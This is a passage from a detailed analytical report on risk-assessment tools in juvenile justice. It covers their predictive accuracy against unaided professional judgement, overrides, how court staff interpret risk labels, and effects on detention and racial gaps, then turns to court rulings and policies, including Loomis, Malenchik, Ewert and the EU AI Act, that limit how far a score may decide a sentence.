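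A statistically significant advantage can still be small. The table shows older pooled AUCs that give an idea of its size. They come from two meta-analyses covered in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews) by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021).

| Outcome and meta-analysis | Unaided judgement | Actuarial tools | Structured professional judgement |
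|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual reoffending (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Violent reoffending (same) | 0.56 | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Any reoffending (same) | 0.53 | 0.75 | Not reported |
| Any reoffending (Guy, 2008) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

For sexual reoffending, the gap between 0.62 and 0.68 is modest. Structured professional judgement did not do significantly better than unaided judgement, but only six studies had tested structured judgement for this outcome. In the first of the two meta-analyses, unaided judgement predicted general reoffending about as well as guessing.

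These older figures call for caution because each average comes from a different set of studies. Tools and professionals were mostly tested on different people over different periods, which alone could create a gap between the averages. Viljoen and colleagues rated 41 of the 46 original studies of unaided judgement as having a high risk of bias. About two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and most concerned adults.

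Only 15 of the 46 studies used a professional's explicit rating of risk. In 19, researchers inferred the professional's opinion from a legal decision. If a hospital or parole board released someone, for example, they assumed it had considered that person low-risk. But a judge may lock up a low-risk person as punishment or release a high-risk one because the jail is full. Most of the unaided judgements also came from everyday practice, where professionals could act on their predictions. If they arranged closer supervision and it prevented an offence, their prediction would look wrong. This could not happen with the tools, because researchers always scored them purely for research.

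The 2025 meta-analysis included only direct comparisons, so it avoids averaging unrelated studies and is much better evidence. Jodi Viljoen, first author on both reviews, also helped develop a risk tool for adolescents. None of the studies in the umbrella review tested that tool, and Viljoen receives nothing from its sales.

Nobody has established why tools do better. They may direct assessors to the factors that predict reoffending, or combine those factors more sensibly. They may also limit the effect of first impressions, which can lead assessors to look for facts that confirm them. Tools that come with reoffending rates could correct the common tendency to overestimate how many people reoffend.

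Feedback may also improve people's predictions. In one experiment, members of the public read short descriptions of adult defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of the Florida dispute. However, they were told after each of their 50 predictions whether it was right. In a later experiment without feedback, the tools were significantly more accurate than the participants. Few clinicians or judges find out what happened to the young people they assessed, so their situation is closer to the later experiment.

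Unaided judgement also has racial biases. Viljoen and colleagues cite research suggesting that professionals without a tool tend to see Black youths as more dangerous than white youths, and to blame their offences on character more than on circumstances. Few researchers have compared these biases with those of the tools.

### What overrides do to accuracy

The available evidence suggests that predictions usually become less accurate when professionals use their own judgement to override an actuarial score. A 2026 review, *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, describes a meta-analysis of 118 studies, covering more than 45,000 people who had offended sexually, in which accuracy tended to fall when clinicians adjusted actuarial scores. This finding is not specific to adolescents, so it is only indirect evidence about probation officers who override YLS/CMI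 scores.

Research on young people shows more about the direction of overrides than about their accuracy. *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) reports that overrides in juvenile cases often lead to harsher sanctions, such as electronic monitoring, or to placement away from home. An upward override is justified as a prediction only if the young people officers move up reoffend about as often as those already at the higher level.

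The hypothetical tool from the earlier discussion of accuracy shows how demanding that test is. At a base rate of 10.9%, it labelled 377 of 1,000 young people high risk, and 65 of them (17%) reoffended. Of the other 623, 44 (7%) reoffended. Suppose officers move 60 of the 623 up to high risk. If they choose no better than chance, about four of the 60 will reoffend, and the share of correct high-risk labels will fall from 17% to 16%. To keep it at 17%, officers would have to find about ten of the reoffenders the tool had missed, more than twice as many as they would find by chance.

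Some officers will manage that when they know something important that the tool leaves out. In the invented case of Owen, the clinician knew that his aunt expected him to keep babysitting the children he had abused. That is a better reason for an override than the seriousness of the offence or an impression that a boy is sullen. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* warns that an override may reflect the assessor's moral judgement of the person or the act, which brings back the bias the tool was meant to reduce. Agencies can guard against this by making assessors record the reason for every override and checking later whether those young people reoffended.

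The findings on overrides may not apply to structured professional judgement, since the risk levels that assessors judged using the ERASOR predicted reoffending about as well as its item totals. But Chu and colleagues note that very few studies of youths who had offended sexually make this comparison. Researchers often test only the total, and Chevalier (2017) points out that assessors are not supposed to use these tools that way.

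### How judges and probation officers read a risk level

A judge who reads "high risk" has to decide what it means. To study how people interpret such labels, McPhee and colleagues sent an invented case to court and probation staff in 26 American states and analysed 309 responses, about 80% from probation officers and 15% from judges and magistrates. In the case, Michael, aged 15, had been arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied his race (Black or white) and his risk level (low, moderate, high or very high). Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. They then read more about his life, learned that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a facility, or to recommend doing so.

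Participants also estimated reoffending for young people in general at each level. The table shows the average answers.

| Risk level | Michael, any new crime | Young people in general, any new crime | Young people in general, new violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 53% or 55% (the article gives both) | 73% | 57% |

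The average estimates rose with the risk level, but individual answers varied widely. When the description called Michael low-risk, estimates ranged from 0 to 50%. At the higher levels, some participants put his chance of reoffending at 80 or 90%. Two officers could therefore read the same low-risk report and reach different conclusions, one thinking he was almost certain not to reoffend and the other thinking he was as likely to reoffend as not.

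Many of the estimates were probably too high. The average estimate for high-risk young people in general was 61%. Baird and colleagues found lower reoffending rates in every high-risk group they measured except boys in Solano County, although their rates usually counted only findings of guilt and so missed some offences.

Thirty-three participants said that reports in their area gave a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 worked in states whose tools have no such data. McPhee and colleagues suspect that these participants confused the percentage with a percentile, which shows how a score ranks against other people's. A boy at the 80th percentile scored higher than 80% of the comparison group, but his chance of reoffending could still be 20%.

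The risk level influenced placement decisions only through these personal estimates. Each step up in risk level raised the estimated chance of reoffending by about 18.5 percentage points, and each extra point on that estimate raised the stated likelihood of placement by 0.19 points. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about 3.5 points per step. After accounting for the estimate, the researchers found no significant direct effect of risk level. The published table gives −1.53 for both the direct and total effects, which cannot both be right if the indirect effect is 3.5. Whichever figure is correct, one step in risk level changed the likelihood of placement by only about two points overall.

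A more serious violation might have produced a larger effect. On average, participants put their likelihood of revoking Michael's probation at only 10.5%, and most preferred a drug or mental health assessment, treatment or a warning. They estimated a slightly higher chance of reoffending when Michael was white (41%) than when he was Black (36%), but his race did not significantly change the risk level's effect on placement. People who know that researchers may be studying race can choose their answers carefully, so this is weak evidence about what happens in court.

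The researchers excluded 221 people who failed checks on whether they had taken in the basic facts. Of these, 123 got the risk level wrong or skipped the question. People are probably less attentive in an online survey than in a real hearing, but these failures still cast doubt on the assumption that readers will notice and remember a risk level just because a report states it.

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, tested whether including a risk-assessment tool in a report influences judges. They surveyed 170 judges and used the answers of 139 in an experiment about an adolescent who had admitted a theft. Each judge read a report that described the adolescent as having either many risk factors or few. Half of the versions also mentioned a tool and gave its rating. The rating did not significantly change where judges would place the adolescent, or how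 treatable or blameworthy they thought he was. For the high-risk adolescent, however, judges who saw the rating recommended more intensive programmes and agreed more about which programmes he needed.

This counts against the fear that a "high risk" label will make judges give up on a young person. But the experimental groups had only 28 to 45 members each, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on placement. Fewer than 7% of the invited judges gave usable answers, and judges who volunteer for a study of risk tools may be unusually interested in them.

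### Whether adopting a tool changes who is locked up

Supporters expect tools to reduce custody by identifying young people who can safely stay at home, while critics expect them to widen racial gaps. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues tested both expectations in a 2019 review, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention*, which covered 22 studies of more than 1.4 million people. Thirteen of the studies concerned adolescents in the juvenile system. Most compared outcomes before and after an agency adopted a tool, and only one assigned people at random.

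The review reports odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower after the tool was introduced. For example, if 40% of young people were in custody before, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean about 30% were in custody afterward.

| Outcome | All studies (95% interval) | Without studies at serious risk of bias |
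|---|---|---|
| Any restrictive placement | 0.63 (0.48–0.82) | 0.70 (0.44–1.10) |
| Detention before trial | 0.52 (0.36–0.75) | Not reported separately |
| Placement after sentencing or adjudication | 0.86 (0.59–1.26) | Unchanged, none excluded |
| Any reoffending | 0.85 (0.73–0.97) | 0.90 (0.79–1.02) |

Across all the studies, using the tools appears to reduce both custody and reoffending, but neither result is statistically significant when the weakest studies are excluded. Viljoen and colleagues rate the strength of the evidence as low for both. The reduction in custody is clearest for detention before trial, where agencies use brief checklists. It is not significant for disposition, the decision for which juvenile courts use tools such as the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI.

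Several agencies had introduced other reforms at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in detention was due to the tool. Some had joined a national programme to reduce juvenile detention, which also created alternatives to it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, detention was already falling before the county adopted the tool.

The most careful studies of disposition matched similar young people from before and after a site adopted a tool, and their results varied by site. At six sites that adopted the SAVRY or the YLS/CMI, placements fell at two, stayed about the same at three and rose at one. Where placements fell, the rates dropped from 46–47% to 31–33%. Where they rose, the rate went from 8% to 21%. Using a tool could plausibly cause both changes, if a severe court learns from the scores that many of its young people are low-risk and a lenient one learns that some are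 not. But unusually high and low rates also tend to move back towards the average without any change in practice.

A tool changes little if staff ignore it. At one of the six sites, staff assessed only 42% of the eligible young people. In Kentucky, judges released slightly more adult defendants after the law required a tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. In an experiment in Philadelphia, when judges in adult cases departed from the tool, they were usually stricter. As the political climate there hardened, overrides became very common and detention rose. Florida officials first adopted their tool to reduce juvenile detention. After a much-publicised case in which an adolescent allegedly murdered a British tourist, courts there widened the detention criteria and apparently adjusted the tool to match.

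The evidence on racial gaps is even more limited. Only six of the studies reported placement rates for people from racial and ethnic minorities, and all six concerned detention before trial. In five of them, fewer people from minorities were detained after the tool was introduced. The gap can still widen if detention falls faster for white people. Of the five studies that examined the gap, two found that it narrowed, one found that it widened, one found no change, and one had mixed results.

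The best outcome was in Multnomah County, Oregon, where detention admissions fell by 57% for African American youths and 41% for white youths. The tool's designers had tried to avoid racial bias in the items, for example by asking whether the young person had a responsible adult rather than whether the family was intact. By contrast, a report on the national detention programme found larger reductions for white youths. All but one of the studies on minority placements had a serious risk of bias, so they are weak evidence for both supporters and critics. None of them tested the longer tools that courts use at disposition.

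### Matching services to needs

A total score may help an agency decide how much supervision to provide, but it does not show what to treat. Suppose two boys each score 15 on the YLS/CMI, including two points for past offences. The first boy's other points come from education (6), peers (4) and leisure (3), and the second's from family (6), substance abuse (5) and personality (2). Their risk level is the same, but the first boy may need help getting back into school and an activity away from his present friends, while the second may need family therapy and drug treatment.

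An officer matches services to needs by looking at the separate areas of the assessment rather than the total score, picking out the changeable ones that seem to contribute to the offending, and finding a service for each. This is the need principle of the risk-need-responsivity model. Researchers can check the case plan against the assessment. Luong (2007) did this in *Risk Assessment and Community Management* for 193 young people on probation in Saskatoon and Regina, whom youth workers had assessed with a Saskatchewan version of the Level of Service Inventory.

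Luong counted a plan as appropriate in an area if it offered a service for an identified need, or no service where there was no need. Luong classed an identified need without a service as under-treatment, and a service without an identified need as over-treatment. If the first boy's plan consisted of drug counselling and help with school, the help with school would be appropriate. His needs in peers and leisure would count as two instances of under-treatment, and the counselling as one of over-treatment.

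Over an average follow-up of 644 days, 62% of the young people reoffended. Each appropriate intervention in the plan was associated with 24% lower odds of reoffending, and each unmet need with 91% higher odds. If a young person's chance of reoffending were otherwise 50%, it would be about 43% with one more appropriate intervention, or 66% with one more unmet need. Over-treatment was not significantly related to reoffending.

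The size of the second figure is suspicious because a count of unmet needs partly measures how many problems a person had at the start. A young person with six identified needs can have up to six unmet ones, while someone with a single need can have only one. These two estimates adjust for ethnicity and length of follow-up but not for the total risk score. Families who refuse help, or move away before it begins, may also differ in ways that affect reoffending. The plan shows what the youth worker intended, which may be more than the young person received. Luong's supervisor, Stephen Wormith, co-authored the tool.

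Still, the result is consistent with other research. In the probation study cited in the guidebook by Vincent, Guy and Grisso, young people whose services matched their needs also reoffended much less often. Luong describes a 1990 meta-analysis of correctional treatment that compared services following the model's principles with other responses. For young offenders, the average correlation between receiving such services and not reoffending was 0.29. It was 0.13 for services the researchers could not classify and slightly negative for inappropriate services and for punishment alone. If half of those studied reoffended and the groups were equal in size, a correlation of 0.29 would mean reoffending rates of about 36% with appropriate services and 64% without. These correlations depend on how the researchers classified each programme, and the lead author, Don Andrews, was another co-author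 of the Saskatchewan tool.

How often agencies meet the needs they identify is much less clear. Luong found that youth workers in Saskatchewan used the assessment to guide both supervision and services. McPhee and colleagues cite more recent research and describe the matching of services to needs as inconsistent. Most of their own participants, though, recognised that a boy who used marijuana might need treatment. Agencies can also fail to match the amount of supervision to the level of risk. Luong reviews an American study of more than 1,000 people in intensive supervision programmes, in which fewer than one in five received the amount of contact that suited their risk. Among high-risk people, 33% of those who got enough contact reoffended, compared with 47% of those who did not. Matching also depends on which services exist locally, since an officer cannot refer a girl to family therapy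 in a county that has none.

### What a score means after treatment

A young person scored before treatment may have changed by the time a court reviews the case. Rescoring with a static tool such as the JSORRAT-II cannot show improvement, while a tool with dynamic items can show it only if someone rates the young person again.

The reoffending rate attached to an old score can also mislead. In an invented example, 100 boys have the same score. Fifty complete treatment, and 10% of them reoffend, while 20% of the other 50 do. A study that combines the two groups will report a rate of 15% for that score, but the better estimate is 10% for a boy who finished treatment and 20% for one who didn't. In real life, the boys who finish treatment may have been less likely to reoffend from the start. Either way, whether a boy finished is important information that the court has and the original score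 could not include.

In *Changes in J-SOAP-II and SAVRY Scores*, the study of 163 adolescents in residential treatment, falling dynamic scores did not predict less sexual, violent or general reoffending, and neither did increases in protective factors.

One possible reason is that change is harder to measure than risk at a single time, because both ratings contain error. If the two ratings are equally reliable and equally spread out, then

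Reliability of the change = (reliability of each rating − correlation between the two ratings) ÷ (1 − correlation between the two ratings)

If scores have a reliability of 0.80 and the admission and discharge scores correlate at 0.60, the change between them has a reliability of 0.50, so half of the variation in measured change is error. Staff may also give better ratings to boys who have learned what to say in therapy, and good behaviour in a residential programme may not last at home. A sample of this size includes few sexual reoffenders, so a study could easily miss a real but modest benefit.

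A new rating is more useful than an old one for deciding what help a young person needs next. It can show that he has stopped using drugs or gone back to school, and that his plan should change. But a court has little basis for converting a ten-point drop in the score into a specific reduction in the chance of reoffending, or for treating a score that has not dropped as proof that treatment failed.

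## What courts and lawmakers allow a score to decide

Judges usually treat a risk score as one piece of evidence among several, and the leading appeal rulings support that practice. Courts readily let a score inform treatment and supervision, but they are much warier of letting it lengthen a sentence, because a sentence is supposed to fit the offence and the offender's responsibility for it.

### How judges used scores in 50 cases

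For *The Use of the SAVRY and YLS/CMI in Adolescent Court Proceedings*, Urquhart and Viljoen (2014) searched legal databases for youth cases decided up to August 2013 that mentioned either tool. They found 50, of which 34 were Canadian, 12 American and four British or Australian. Some involved the LSI-SK, a Saskatchewan tool related to the YLS/CMI, and the researchers grouped the two together. About two-thirds of the cases were sentencing or disposition hearings. Another 13 concerned transfer to an adult court or, in Canada, an adult sentence from a youth court.

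In 29 of the 50 cases, the judge gave the assessment some weight alongside other factors. The judge disregarded it or gave it no clear weight in 19, and gave it great weight in only two. In one of those, a 2010 Canadian case, the judge kept a youth in custody largely because a SAVRY assessment had found a high risk of violence. Risk is at most one consideration at an ordinary sentencing hearing, but here the legal question was whether the youth was likely to commit a serious violent offence if released early.

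Judges reported the overall risk level in 48 of the 50 cases. Counting each tool separately, they named specific risk factors for only about a third of the assessments and protective factors for about a fifth. Only three decisions described the risk factors as changeable. The courts were therefore mostly using the overall risk level, which is the least helpful part of an assessment for planning treatment. In some cases, judges took a lack of protective factors as a sign that the young person was unlikely to be rehabilitated.

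These counts come from written decisions, and legal databases contain far more contested cases than routine ones. A judge can also rely on a score without saying so.

Judges raised concerns about the tools in nine cases, a prosecutor in one and a defence lawyer in one. Urquhart and Viljoen attribute six of these 11 cases to a single judge, so the objections were less widespread than the total suggests. Their list of the six seems to contain an error, because their appendix gives one, *R. v. D. (T.P.)*, as a Nova Scotia decision. Judge Whelan of the Saskatchewan Provincial Court decided the other five, and also *R. v. K.L.C.* (2004).

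### The argument against sentencing by score

Judge Whelan set out the objection most fully in *R. v. R. (S.M.)* in 2004. Canada's Youth Criminal Justice Act, which had come into force the year before, requires a youth sentence to be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to the young person's responsibility for it.

A risk score measures neither of these. Most items on the YLS/CMI concern things like family, school and leisure, so a boy who stole a bicycle could easily score higher than one who stabbed someone. Judge Whelan added that future crime has no bearing on proportionality, since an offence does not become more serious because the offender may commit another. If a court uses the score anyway, the sentence depends on how closely a young person resembles others who reoffended, which the judge called "statistical justice".

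The judge accepted that an assessment can identify a young person's needs and suggest how to meet them. But because of the danger of misuse and prejudice, the judge refused to consider the assessed risk when choosing the sentence.

Much of this wording matches *Youth Risk/Need Assessment*, a 2003 Department of Justice Canada research paper by Hannah-Moffat and Maurutto. Both texts state that "the use of actuarial tools in sentencing could amount to" statistical justice, with the same citation for the phrase. A lawyer who cites both the ruling and the paper is therefore not citing two independent authorities.

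The paper also contains the claim that the scores do not predict serious offences, which is missing from the passage Urquhart and Viljoen quote from the ruling. That claim is too strong, since the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI both predict violent reoffending somewhat better than chance. The legal argument is better without it, because even a perfect forecast would not show what someone deserves for a past act.

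The tools' frequent errors are a separate reason not to confine someone because of a label, but that argument would weaken if the tools became more accurate.

### Replies to the argument

Judge Whelan's reasoning is a convincing argument against lengthening a sentence because of a high score, but a less convincing one for ignoring the score altogether. The Act also requires judges to choose the least restrictive sentence that can achieve its purpose and the one most likely to rehabilitate the young person. Those choices involve prediction, and a judge who ignores the score has to rely on unaided judgement, which is usually less accurate.

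If an offence could justify anything from a year's probation to four months in custody, a low score is a good reason to give a boy probation, and the sentence is still proportionate. By the same reasoning, another boy could be sent to custody for the same offence because his score was high. Some people will accept this because neither boy gets more than his offence can justify, but others will object that two boys who did the same thing should get the same sentence.

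Needs and risk are also hard to separate. The YLS/CMI risk score is the sum of a young person's scores in the areas that describe their needs. A judge who reads that a girl has serious problems at home, at school and with drugs can guess that her total is high, even if the report omits it.

Talking about a young person's needs instead of their risk does not always protect them. In *R. v. G. (H.W.)* (2003), Judge Whelan warned that a well-meant assessment could lead courts to impose conditions that interfere unnecessarily with a young person's liberty. Each extra condition is also one more that the young person could breach. Maurutto (2007), in *Understanding risk in the context of the Youth Criminal Justice Act*, notes that many risk indicators are associated with poverty and social disadvantage. If courts respond to every need with a condition, the most disadvantaged young people may receive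 the most intrusive sentences.

Relying too heavily on a score can also be a problem before a case reaches court. In the early 2000s, Ottawa police were testing a short version of the YLS/CMI to help decide which young people to divert from court. According to the Department of Justice Canada paper, none of the tool's questions covered the offence, the harm it had caused or the victim's willingness to take part in an alternative to court. An officer who relied on the score alone could have denied a boy diversion because of his family and friends, even if his offence was trivial.

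### Why other courts kept the scores

Two Saskatchewan judges went further and ruled that pre-sentence reports must not mention risk assessments. The Crown challenged those rulings in *R. v. Q. (K.)* (2006) and won. A provincial official had sworn that every report explained its purpose and that a high likelihood of reoffending was not a recommendation for custody. The judge who heard the challenge accepted this and held that a youth court had no authority to exclude the LSI-SK risk assessment from the reports.

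A standard explanation offers little protection if the rest of the report points towards custody. Most of the probation officers interviewed for the Department of Justice Canada paper said they recommended sentences, although Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal had ruled that this was not part of their job. Maurutto cites Canadian studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which recommendations and sentences matched in up to 80% of cases. This figure does not measure the officers' influence, since they may partly have been recommending what they expected the judge to do, but it suggests that few judges strongly disagreed with the reports they received.

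*Q. (K.)* reached Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal in 2007, and six years later reports in the province still contained risk assessments. By then Judge Whelan had become less strict about them. In *R. v. R.H.* (2013), the Saskatchewan Provincial Court sentenced a 13-year-old from the Peter Ballantyne First Nation who, at 12, had broken into his aunt's home and taken her 20-month-old daughter. The girl was returned the same day. Judge Whelan held that risk conclusions and the information behind them could "inform the court", which must weigh their relevance and reliability, but the court still could not sentence the boy for what he might do. He received eight months in open custody, the less restrictive kind, and four months of community supervision, followed by probation.

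Some courts have found a structured assessment more persuasive than an unstructured one. In *R. v. Casavant*, an Alberta case from 2009, two psychiatrists had assessed the same adolescent, one using the SAVRY and the other relying on general professional opinion. The judge preferred the SAVRY-based assessment because it stood up to cross-examination and had not changed radically over time.

However, *Casavant* only weakly supports relying on scores. Both psychiatrists rated the adolescent high risk, so the judge did not have to choose between different predictions. The judge preferred the SAVRY opinion for its consistency, and made no finding that the tool was accurate enough to decide the case.

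Canadian judges as a group seem to have been more receptive to risk assessments than Judge Whelan. In a 2005 survey cited by Urquhart and Viljoen, 68% agreed that pre-sentence reports should include them, while 21% were openly opposed. Many of the opponents doubted that the tools were valid and reliable, which is a different objection from the one about proportionality.

### When the question is an adult sentence

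The consequences are greatest when a court decides whether to treat a young person as an adult. In the 2009 Minnesota case *In re J. R. L.*, a trial judge had to consider the boy's previous record of delinquency and counted SAVRY ratings and clinical reports as part of it. The appeal court held that this was wrong because a rating of future risk is not a finding that someone has committed an offence. It still upheld the boy's transfer to adult court because the mistake was not serious enough to justify reversal.

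Canada's Supreme Court clarified the rules for giving young people adult sentences in July 2025, when it decided two murder cases, *R. v. I.M.* (2025) and its companion, *R. v. S.B.* (2025). The test the Court set out limits what a risk score could prove, though neither decision sets a rule for risk scores.

Under the test, the prosecution must first prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the young person had an adult's maturity and capacity for moral judgement at the time of the offence. This proof rebuts the presumption that young people are less blameworthy than adults. The seriousness of the offence is irrelevant at this stage. The prosecution must then satisfy the judge that a youth sentence would be too short to hold the young person accountable.

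A risk score is little help with the first part of the test, because it estimates later behaviour and the court is examining past maturity. On the SAVRY, impulsivity and delinquent friends raise the risk, but the Supreme Court regards impulsiveness and susceptibility to influence by others as possible signs of immaturity, which favour a youth sentence. A court that took a high score as evidence of adult maturity could therefore be relying on traits that suggest immaturity.

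The Court also held that judges cannot reduce the question of maturity to a "rigid formula or checklist". They may hear expert evidence but do not need it. The common-sense observation that 17-year-olds are generally more mature than 14-year-olds cannot replace a finding about the individual, and a reoffending rate from a validation study probably cannot either.

I.M. was 17 years and five months old when he took part in a robbery in which another 17-year-old was stabbed to death. He joined partly to prove himself to adult friends, and four days later he told a schoolmate about it. The Court saw bravado and immaturity in this. It replaced his life sentence with the maximum youth sentence for first-degree murder, six years in custody and four under supervision.

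S.B. was 16 when he shot another 16-year-old. The Court upheld his life sentence, with no parole for ten years, because he had planned the killing, directed the others and organised the cover-up. It also counted his troublesome conduct in custody against him.

A risk assessment could matter in the second part of the test, where the prospects of rehabilitation are relevant. The original judge in S.B.'s case ordered a psychological assessment, but S.B. refused to take part on his lawyer's advice because he was facing other charges. A forensic psychologist reviewed the file instead and reported "serious concerns" about his antisocial attitudes and behaviour. The judge used the review but did not hold the refusal against S.B. Such a review may be the best evidence available, despite the limits of judging someone from a file.

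### Leading rulings on adults

The best-known rulings on risk scores concern adults. They do not bind juvenile courts in other jurisdictions, but they address the same problem and often involve related tools.

In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court considered the LSI-R, the adult inventory on which the YLS/CMI is based. It held that a judge may use a score to help decide how someone serves a sentence, but not how long the sentence is, and may not treat the score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance. The court set these limits because the probation officer's ratings may differ from what the judge finds after hearing the evidence, and because, according to its manual, the tool was never designed to establish a just penalty.

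An Indiana appeal court had earlier called relying on scoring models to determine a sentence an abuse of discretion. The state's Supreme Court disagreed and encouraged judges to consider scores where possible. It also rejected the complaint that a score duplicates facts already before the court, because pieces of evidence often overlap. They do, but the overlap is harder to notice in a total score. A judge who has already taken account of a long criminal record may count it again without realising that it accounts for much of the score.

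The distinction between the length of a sentence and how it is served protects people less than it seems to, because the court allowed a score to inform whether all or part of a sentence is suspended. Two people could each receive a three-year sentence, but one could go to prison and the other home on probation, partly because of their scores.

The same limit applies to low scores. In *J.S. v. State* (2010), decided on the same day, a man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have counted his relatively low LSI-R score in his favour. The court held that the judge could disregard it. It made an exception for cases that could end in death or life without parole, where the person deciding the sentence may consider any mitigating circumstance.

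Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached a similar position in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about the commercial tool COMPAS. Eric Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must also explain the other factors that support the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must include a warning about the tool's weaknesses, including its secret method, its reliance on group data and the concern that it may overstate minority defendants' risk of reoffending.

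Such a warning works only if judges can understand a score and give it the right weight. Many of the staff surveyed by McPhee and colleagues did not identify the risk level correctly, so a paragraph of warning in a report may not be enough.

*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned prison decisions, not sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five assessment tools, including the Static-99. Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the federal prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners, because it had not checked whether the tools worked for Indigenous people. The court rejected his constitutional claims and did not ban the tools. The ruling is still useful to defence lawyers because the court treated missing validation research as a legal failing in itself.

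### A boy who had been treated since his assessment

In *J.C.C. v. State* (2008), Indiana's Supreme Court considered whether a boy had to join the sex offender register. He had committed nine offences against younger boys, according to The Indiana Lawyer's report *Court: Rehabilitation evaluation a must*. He spent a year in a state institution, completed a treatment programme there and was released. The state then asked a court to put him on the register. Its expert, a counsellor who worked with juvenile sex offenders, considered him a high risk but had evaluated him only before he entered the institution.

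Indiana law required the state to show by clear and convincing evidence that the boy was likely to commit another sexual offence, and it did not allow the hearing until after his release. The Supreme Court inferred that legislators wanted juveniles to have a chance at rehabilitation before the hearing, and that evidence about his condition before treatment was therefore not enough. The court did not require a new interview, but the expert's testimony or other evidence had to address whether he had been rehabilitated since.

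Even an up-to-date score would be unlikely to meet that standard by itself, because most of the boys rated high risk on New Jersey's scale had no recorded new sexual offence.

The reasoning in *J.C.C.* is also relevant to using the Static-99 for a man whose only sexual offence dates from his youth. The tool has no item for completed treatment, so a court that followed the Indiana approach would want separate evidence about what has changed since then.

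### Rules adopted in advance

Court systems can also set limits before any dispute arises. The Judicial Conference of Indiana's *Policy for Indiana Youth Assessment System* (2010), in the version effective July 2025, assigns a different tool to each stage of a juvenile case. Staff use one for diversion and another for detention. After a court finds that a young person committed the offence, staff use a short screener and give the full assessment only if the result is not low risk. Two more tools cover residential placement and the return home.

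The policy's clearest limit on scores applies at the end of supervision. It advises staff to reassess the young person, but the result "should not be the determining factor" in whether supervision stops. A boy who has done everything the court required should not remain on probation just because his score is still moderate.

At other points the policy gives scores more influence than *Malenchik* allows for adults. Staff use the residential tool to help recommend how long a young person should stay in a facility, whereas an adult's score may not determine the length of a sentence. A juvenile disposition is supposed to provide treatment, which can take longer for someone with more needs. But the young person is locked up whether the purpose is treatment or punishment, so the objection about proportionality still applies.

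The detention tool estimates the risk of reoffending over 12 months, but a young person could have a high risk over that period and still be unlikely to offend before the next hearing.

The European Union regulates the software more directly through its AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that help people assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Police and other law enforcement bodies may use AI to estimate reoffending from more than profiling or personality traits, but the Act classes such systems as high-risk. The developers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of the data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible.

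Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act is unlikely to affect most of the youth tools now in use, because it covers software that infers its results from data, not checklists whose points people chose and add up by hand. It probably would cover machine-learning models like those tested in Catalonia. An agency could face strict duties under the Act for using a simple model fitted to its own cases, but none for using a paper checklist that predicts less well.

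### Safeguards that recur

Several safeguards appear repeatedly in these rulings and policies, although most bind only the courts of one place.

Access to the information behind a score varies. In *G. (H.W.)*, Judge Whelan doubted the assessor's conclusion that the young person had no emotional or mental health problems, and suggested that courts should see the information used to complete the tool. Indiana's policy allows staff to give the score and the assessment document to the court, the young person, the parents and the lawyers on both sides. A defence lawyer who has the item ratings can challenge errors, such as a suspension that never happened or an item scored two points instead of one. The defendant in *Loomis* had less information, since he could check his answers but not how the company weighted them.

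In *R.H.*, Judge Whelan held that a court must not rely on a disputed and damaging fact unless the prosecution proves it beyond a reasonable doubt, and that errors in the reports should be corrected. The Supreme Court of Canada applied the same standard in *I.M.* to disputed facts that support an adult sentence. The rule works well for items about past charges but is harder to apply to ratings of empathy or remorse, which are partly the assessor's opinion.

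Young people should know what an assessment is for. In *R. v. D. (B.H.)* (2006), nobody had told the young person that the interview would produce a risk assessment for the sentencing hearing. The judge ruled the report inadmissible and gave it no weight. This matters because a young person with other charges pending may have good reason not to answer questions, as the refusal in S.B.'s case shows.

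The duty to validate a tool is less firmly established. *Ewert* requires Canada's prison service to investigate whether its tools work for Indigenous prisoners. A Wisconsin ruling requires that judges receive a warning if nobody has validated COMPAS on the state's population, but they may still consider the score. Neither ruling requires a juvenile court to test a tool on local young people before using it.

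Indiana has a stronger requirement for a recent assessment. *J.C.C.* requires evidence from after treatment before a boy goes on the register, and the state's assessment policy calls for reassessment every six months during supervision or residential care. A 14-year-old can change a lot in six months, and the policy lets local agencies reassess more often.

The duty to give reasons does the most to stop judges from relying solely on a score. Under *Loomis*, a judge must give grounds that would support the sentence without the score. A judge could still decide based on the score and look for other grounds afterwards, but the defence can challenge the written reasons, and an appeal court can check whether they justify the sentence.
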